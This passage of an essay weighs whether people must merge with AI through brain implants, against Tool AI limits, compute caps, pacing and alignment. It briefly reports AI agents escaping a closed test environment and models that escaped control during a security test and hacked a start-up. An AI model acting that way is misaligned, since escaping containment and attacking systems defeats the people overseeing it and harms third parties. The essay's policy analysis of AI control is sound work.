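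Even if he is right about both, his prediction wouldn't be a reason to merge. It would only make it urgent to decide how merging should happen: who owns the computers, who can inspect the software, and whether people can refuse. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* (2024), which expects some form of merger, expresses hope that people will be able to opt out for medical, religious or family reasons, but says this may not be possible and calls it the thing "that worries me most."

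### Altman's two arguments

Musk and Buterin use "must" in the second sense: they see a danger and recommend merging as a defence against it. Unlike a prediction, a defence can be judged by whether it would arrive in time, whether it would work, whether its benefits would outweigh its drawbacks, and how it compares with other defences.

Altman's 2017 post contains both views. He wrote that the merge "probably cannot be stopped," and that superhuman AI, genetic enhancement and brain-machine interfaces were all going to happen unless people destroyed themselves first. But he also called a merge the best case, because it might prevent a conflict between species. He ended by asking for worldwide coordination, which people wouldn't need to bring about something that can't be stopped.

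Altman's post makes more sense if "merge" means two things. One is people's entanglement with their phones and feeds, which had already begun and which he thought would deepen whatever anyone did. The other is a "successful merge," in which people don't fade away, and which they still had to work out. On that reading, he was predicting some kind of merger and recommending a good one. But the claim that some merger is inevitable doesn't support the recommendation, since an inevitable merger could be a bad one. Social media, for example, spread around the world without anyone's permission, and by Altman's account it made him angry and unhappy.

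His general reason for thinking AI unstoppable was that scientific advances eventually happen if the laws of physics allow them. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 or 20 countries might have nuclear weapons by 1975. Nine have them now. Many more could build a bomb, but most of them have chosen not to because of treaties, threats and inspections. Nuclear weapons are an imperfect comparison, because a bomb earns no money and AI earns a great deal. Still, their history shows that an advance can be physically possible without being certain to happen soon whatever anyone does, and the Inevitability premise requires something close to that certainty.

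### A defence that arrives late

When Tim Urban of Wait But Why asked Musk why he had chosen brain interfaces over genetics, Musk replied that a human takes twenty years to become an adult and that "we just don't have that amount of time." He estimated that people with no disability would be able to use the interfaces by 2025 to 2027.

Forlini (2026), in *Inside the race to put computers in the human brain*, counted about 26 people using Neuralink's implant in November 2026, all of them severely disabled. No company had a brain implant on the US market. Chad Bouton, who runs the neurotechnology company Neuvotion, told her that the FDA might clear one for patients within three or four years. Musk's deadline is a year away, and he will almost certainly miss it, because Neuralink has only just received permission for its late-stage trial in people with ALS.

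| Forecast | Date it implies | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2007: brain-enhancing robots in the blood | About 2027 | Related work at Subsense is at the mouse stage |
| Musk, 2017: interfaces for people with no disability | 2025–2027 | None on sale, even for patients |
| Mark Zuckerberg, 2017: "some progress" on thinking things to computers | 2042 | Already true for a few patients |
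| Ramez Naam, 2017: people start to get interfaces without a medical need | Perhaps 2067 | Open |

Musk said his estimate depended heavily on regulators and on how well the devices worked in disabled people. Those conditions excuse his forecast, but they don't help his argument for merging, because the devices would arrive just as late whatever caused the delay.

His more recent forecast, that AI will exceed the sum of human intelligence by about 2031, makes the problem worse. Forlini reported that Neuralink grew from 7 patients to 26 in about a year. Even if it kept multiplying its users at that rate, about 18,000 people would have its implant by late 2031, and they would mostly use it to move cursors unless the device had changed a great deal. Neuralink would not reach a billion users until around 2040.

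An advocate could answer that AI will speed up the engineering. AI could plausibly help design electrodes and decode signals, but it is less likely to shorten the slowest part, which is waiting to see how a living brain responds to five years with an implant. An AI good enough to solve neuroscience may also already be the kind of AI that merging was supposed to protect people from.

### If people can coordinate

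Altman calls for worldwide coordination, but if countries can coordinate on how billions of people merge with AI, it is unclear why they couldn't coordinate on slowing AI down.

A decent answer is that the world might manage a common technical standard for brain interfaces but fail to hold a limit on AI, because everyone would gain by keeping the standard. Once most phones use the same charging plug, for example, a manufacturer who chooses a different plug loses customers. A limit on AI would be harder to keep because each party would gain by breaking it, as with the two accountants who would both have been better off without implants.

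But merging also needs the hard kind of agreement. Suppose a million people have excellent links to AI, and one company runs a stronger AI that is linked to nobody. The links don't slow the company down, and its AI doesn't have to wait for a human partner, who would probably add as little as one now does in chess. The million people would be safe only if they could defend themselves with weaker machines, or if somebody stopped the company from building the stronger one. Stopping the company means limiting AI, which advocates of merging say nobody can do.

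This is a serious problem for the No-alternative premise. Advocates present merging as the option left once limits have failed, but in most versions of the future it would work only alongside limits. Advocates can fairly reply that they need a looser limit than their critics do, because governments would only have to keep unattached AI from getting too far ahead of linked people, rather than forbid superintelligence. That might be easier to agree on, since companies could keep building better models, but inspectors would still need to find out what every large data centre was doing.

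The timing problem leads to the same conclusion. Suppose superintelligence would arrive in 2031 and a useful interface for healthy people in 2040. Merging could then serve as a defence only if people delayed superintelligence by nine years. That delay would show that AI can be slowed, and people might reasonably ask whether they still needed the surgery.

### Limits and tools

The physicist Anthony Aguirre rejects the Inevitability premise in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He argues that superhuman general AI is "far from inevitable" and that governments can prevent it. As precedents, he lists the limits people have placed on nuclear technology, space weapons, the bioengineering of humans and eugenics.

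Aguirre's proposal concerns three properties: autonomy (acting independently), generality (coping with many kinds of task) and intelligence (doing the tasks well). People have all three, so a machine that also had all three could replace them. Aguirre wants to keep machines from combining them at or above the level of the best humans. He would allow a system that predicts protein shapes far better than any biologist, provided it does only that and doesn't choose its own projects. He calls such systems Tool AI. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has proposed something similar in an essay carried by interest.co.nz. He wants superintelligence confined to particular domains and "unequivocally subordinate to humanity."

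If the Tool AI approach worked, it would remove the need for merging, because nobody would build AI that makes unaugmented people obsolete. It would also offer much of what attracts people to merging. A doctor with a good diagnostic tool, for example, gains ability from a machine, decides when to use it, and can put it down after work.

To enforce the line, Aguirre proposes that governments require companies to measure and report the computing power they use, and then set hard caps on it. One cap would apply to training a model and another to running it, since a model that runs fast enough can outpace people even if none of its individual outputs is exceptional. Security features in the chips would help with enforcement, much as a phone can block unapproved software. Companies whose systems combined all three properties would be strictly liable for any harm, so a victim wouldn't have to prove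 carelessness, while makers of more limited tools would get legal protection.

The hardest objection to this is that people turn AI tools into agents. A programmer can make a question-answering model act by itself by feeding each answer back to it as the next instruction. Companies have been selling agents of roughly this kind since 2025, so Aguirre's gate is already partly open.

A fixed cap on computing becomes less effective as algorithms improve. If researchers halved the computing needed for the same results each year, then after five years a company could stay under the cap and build a system that would need 32 times the cap today. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap, and companies would object each time.

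*Humanity's Next Leap* argues that because software costs nothing to copy, hard limits would commit governments to using violence anywhere in the world to enforce them, unless they put every data centre under a global body or destroyed them all. Aguirre proposes policing chips instead, because only a handful of companies make the specialised ones, and people can't copy a chip as they copy a file. This is a strong reply for the largest training runs, but a much weaker one for models that people have already downloaded. Hyperdimensional's essay faces the same difficulty. A few paragraphs before it recommends merging, it concedes that the growth of machine intelligence will probably need artificial limits at some point, and asks who would know when to impose them.

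### Slowing down, and making AI safe

Some people would let AI become superhuman but control the speed. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, an early example, proposed that the leading companies agree to limit how much AI's abilities grow each year. It also called for an international authority, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities, that could audit any project above a certain size. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for a "speed limit" on AI development. According to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Amodei also said Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones.

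Advocates of merging should be the keenest supporters of slowing AI development, since their defence is late and needs the time. But the delays on offer would gain them very little. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), modelled Anthropic's six-week delay as postponing dangerous AI by a median of two to three days. One company can do little while its rivals carry on. McConaghy, on a podcast, argued for interfaces by ruling out the alternatives, including slowing down. In the slides for a talk, *Artificial Superintelligence and Brain-Computer Interfaces*, McConaghy writes that there are "no actual brakes." As of December 2026 that is still nearly true, although two leading companies have taken small steps to slow down. Besides Anthropic's delay, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September after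 an AI agent escaped from a closed test environment.

The last alternative is alignment, which means making an AI that reliably does what people want. McConaghy quickly rejects wrapping safety rules around a finished model, because users keep finding ways past the rules. He also considers aligning an AI while it grows. His answer to whether anyone can align something a thousand times smarter than people is "Start with 1x." He raises no objection to this on his slides before moving on to brain interfaces. That is a surprising gap in an argument by elimination, because the AI companies say they are trying to do roughly this, starting with a system about as clever as its makers and going up in checked steps.

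Keep the Future Human, the website of Aguirre's essay, divides alignment into three problems: finding out what people want, building systems that regularly act on it, and making systems that care about what people want rather than just behaving as if they do. A brain interface might help with the first, because it could pick up wishes that people find hard to put into words. It wouldn't obviously help with the other two. People would need all three solved whether or not they merged with AI. If engineers did solve them, most of the fear that drives people towards merging would go away.

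An aligned AI could still serve one company or one government, and people could still gradually lose their influence because nobody needed their work. Aguirre makes a similar point about his own field, warning that many of the risks remain even if alignment succeeds.

### An earlier mistake

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, made the most quoted objection to merging in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He wrote that if people need brain surgery just to survive the threat from their own technology, perhaps they have made a mistake at some point.

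The joke is a very good one, but it needs some care as an argument, because people often adapt their bodies to dangers they have created. Measles can persist only where several hundred thousand people live close together, so in a sense farming and cities created it. People don't conclude from this that cities were a mistake. They vaccinate their children and continue to live in cities.

Superintelligence differs from measles in two ways. The measles vaccine is cheap and known to work, and the interface is neither. Cities had also existed for thousands of years before anyone invented the vaccine, whereas nobody has yet built a superintelligence. Advice to avoid creating a danger is useful only before the danger exists, so Russell's objection is strongest now and would lose most of its force once someone built a superintelligence.

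The usual reply is that limits may not hold, so it would be wise to keep merging in reserve. Buterin's advice to explore ten routes at once is a sensible version of this. Suppose limits have a 50% chance of holding, and merging has a 10% chance of keeping people in control if they fail. Having both then raises the chance of staying in control from 50% to 55%.

The reserve plan does harm if it makes people try less hard at the main one. A minister who believes that citizens will soon be able to keep up with any machine has less reason to fight for an unpopular treaty. In this example, if this belief lowered the chance that limits hold from 50% to 44%, the reserve plan would do slightly more harm than good. The figures are invented, but the comparison doesn't depend much on them, because a backup with a small chance of working can't make up for much damage to the main plan. The damage comes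 from telling the public that nothing else can work, and researchers can work on brain interfaces without doing that.

### Altman and Brockman change the order

Altman's position has changed considerably since 2017, when he called it a failure of imagination to assume that people would never build things smarter than themselves. On 30 November 2026, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future* on the company's website. They call human control both the reason to keep building AI and the reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people." They say they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. Altman may still expect someone to build it, but he now treats not building it as an option and asks every leading company to make the same commitment.

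Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, sets out two principles from Altman and Brockman. Companies should agree on limits that can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and they should have to show that their safeguards are good enough before they pass each threshold. One reason Altman and Brockman gave is that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond people's control if it were "vastly beyond our understanding," as quoted by Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*. Connecting such an AI to someone's brain wouldn't by itself make it easier to understand.

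The clause about human abilities reverses the old argument. In the version Musk gave Urban, AI advances first and people get implants to catch up. Under the new proposal, AI is held back, and anything that makes people more capable allows it to advance a little further. Merging would then be one way to raise the limit on AI, along with better schools and tools, and nobody would have to merge to survive. Altman, as a co-founder of Merge Labs, would still have something to gain from merging. But the device he said he wanted in August 2025 was modest. According to R&D World, he wanted to think something and have ChatGPT respond, and added, "Maybe I want read-only."

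The effect of a rule that limits AI to a multiple of human ability depends on whether what people can do with AI's help counts as human ability. Suppose the rule lets AI be ten times as capable as people, and an unaided person scores 1. AI may then reach 10. If people using that AI can do half of what it does, they score 5, and counting that as human ability raises the limit to 50. With an AI at 50 they score 25, so the limit becomes 250, and it keeps rising fivefold each time. If only unaided ability counts, the limit stays at 10. A brain interface would make it harder to decide what counts, because the purpose of merging is to blur the line between a person's abilities and the machine's.

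Altman and Brockman favour measuring progress by perplexity, a numerical score of how well a model predicts text. But Faisal notes that Jakub Pachocki, who proposed it, admits that it is hard to compare between companies and misses the gains a model gets from reasoning step by step. It is also an odd measure for a limit set relative to people. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that even small models of the time beat people at predicting the next word, though those models did not threaten human control.

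The philosopher and education writer Stephen Downes, in *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), called the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits." That is a little harsh, since a requirement to prove safeguards before each step would constrain a company if anyone enforced it, though as yet nobody would. Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. They also differ about the risks and the safeguards, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026), but agree that handing control to AI would be a "terrible idea."

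### Musk stops looking for the brake

In March 2023, Musk signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. By July 2026, he was telling *The Economist* that he doubted people would be in control in ten years and that he couldn't stop AI if he wanted to. АПН's *Илон Маск рассказал "Экономисту", что наступит век всеобщего изобилия* (2026, in Russian) reports that he also said that even if there were a stop button, it would probably be better not to press it, because the most likely outcome is abundance for everyone.

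The remark about the button matters more than the one about control. Someone who thinks AI can't be stopped has a reason to look for a defence, but if they wouldn't stop it anyway, they are making a bet and have to defend the odds. Musk has put the chance of catastrophe at 10 to 20%. According to 赵's *马斯克最新访谈*, a Chinese account of the interview, the interviewer asked whether he would board a rocket with that chance of exploding, and he said yes. Many explorers have accepted worse odds for themselves, but they didn't impose the risk on everyone else. The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026) pointed out that Musk had recorded the interview the day before OpenAI revealed that some of its models had escaped control during a security test and hacked a start-up.

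Musk had long warned that humanity might turn out to be only the "biological bootloader" for machine intelligence, the phrase Altman used in 2017 for the outcome a merge was meant to avoid. In October, Musk said that this role could count as success if superintelligence spread beyond Earth, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026). Humanity could meet that standard without keeping any control.

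He also described a different safeguard. In a conversation with his biographer Walter Isaacson, broadcast on 20 October, he said that since no individual could halt AI, he would rather take part than watch. 虎嗅网's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), a Chinese digest of the interview, reports that he wants developers to give AI a deep concern for truth and a curiosity about the universe. A curious AI, he argued, would find human civilisation interesting and so would want to preserve it. This plan depends on alignment, that is, on giving AI the right motives, and requires no implant or bandwidth. It is also less ambitious than his 2017 argument. He compared people's position to that of chimpanzees in a nature reserve, whom humans mostly watch from a distance and who don't decide the reserve's boundaries.
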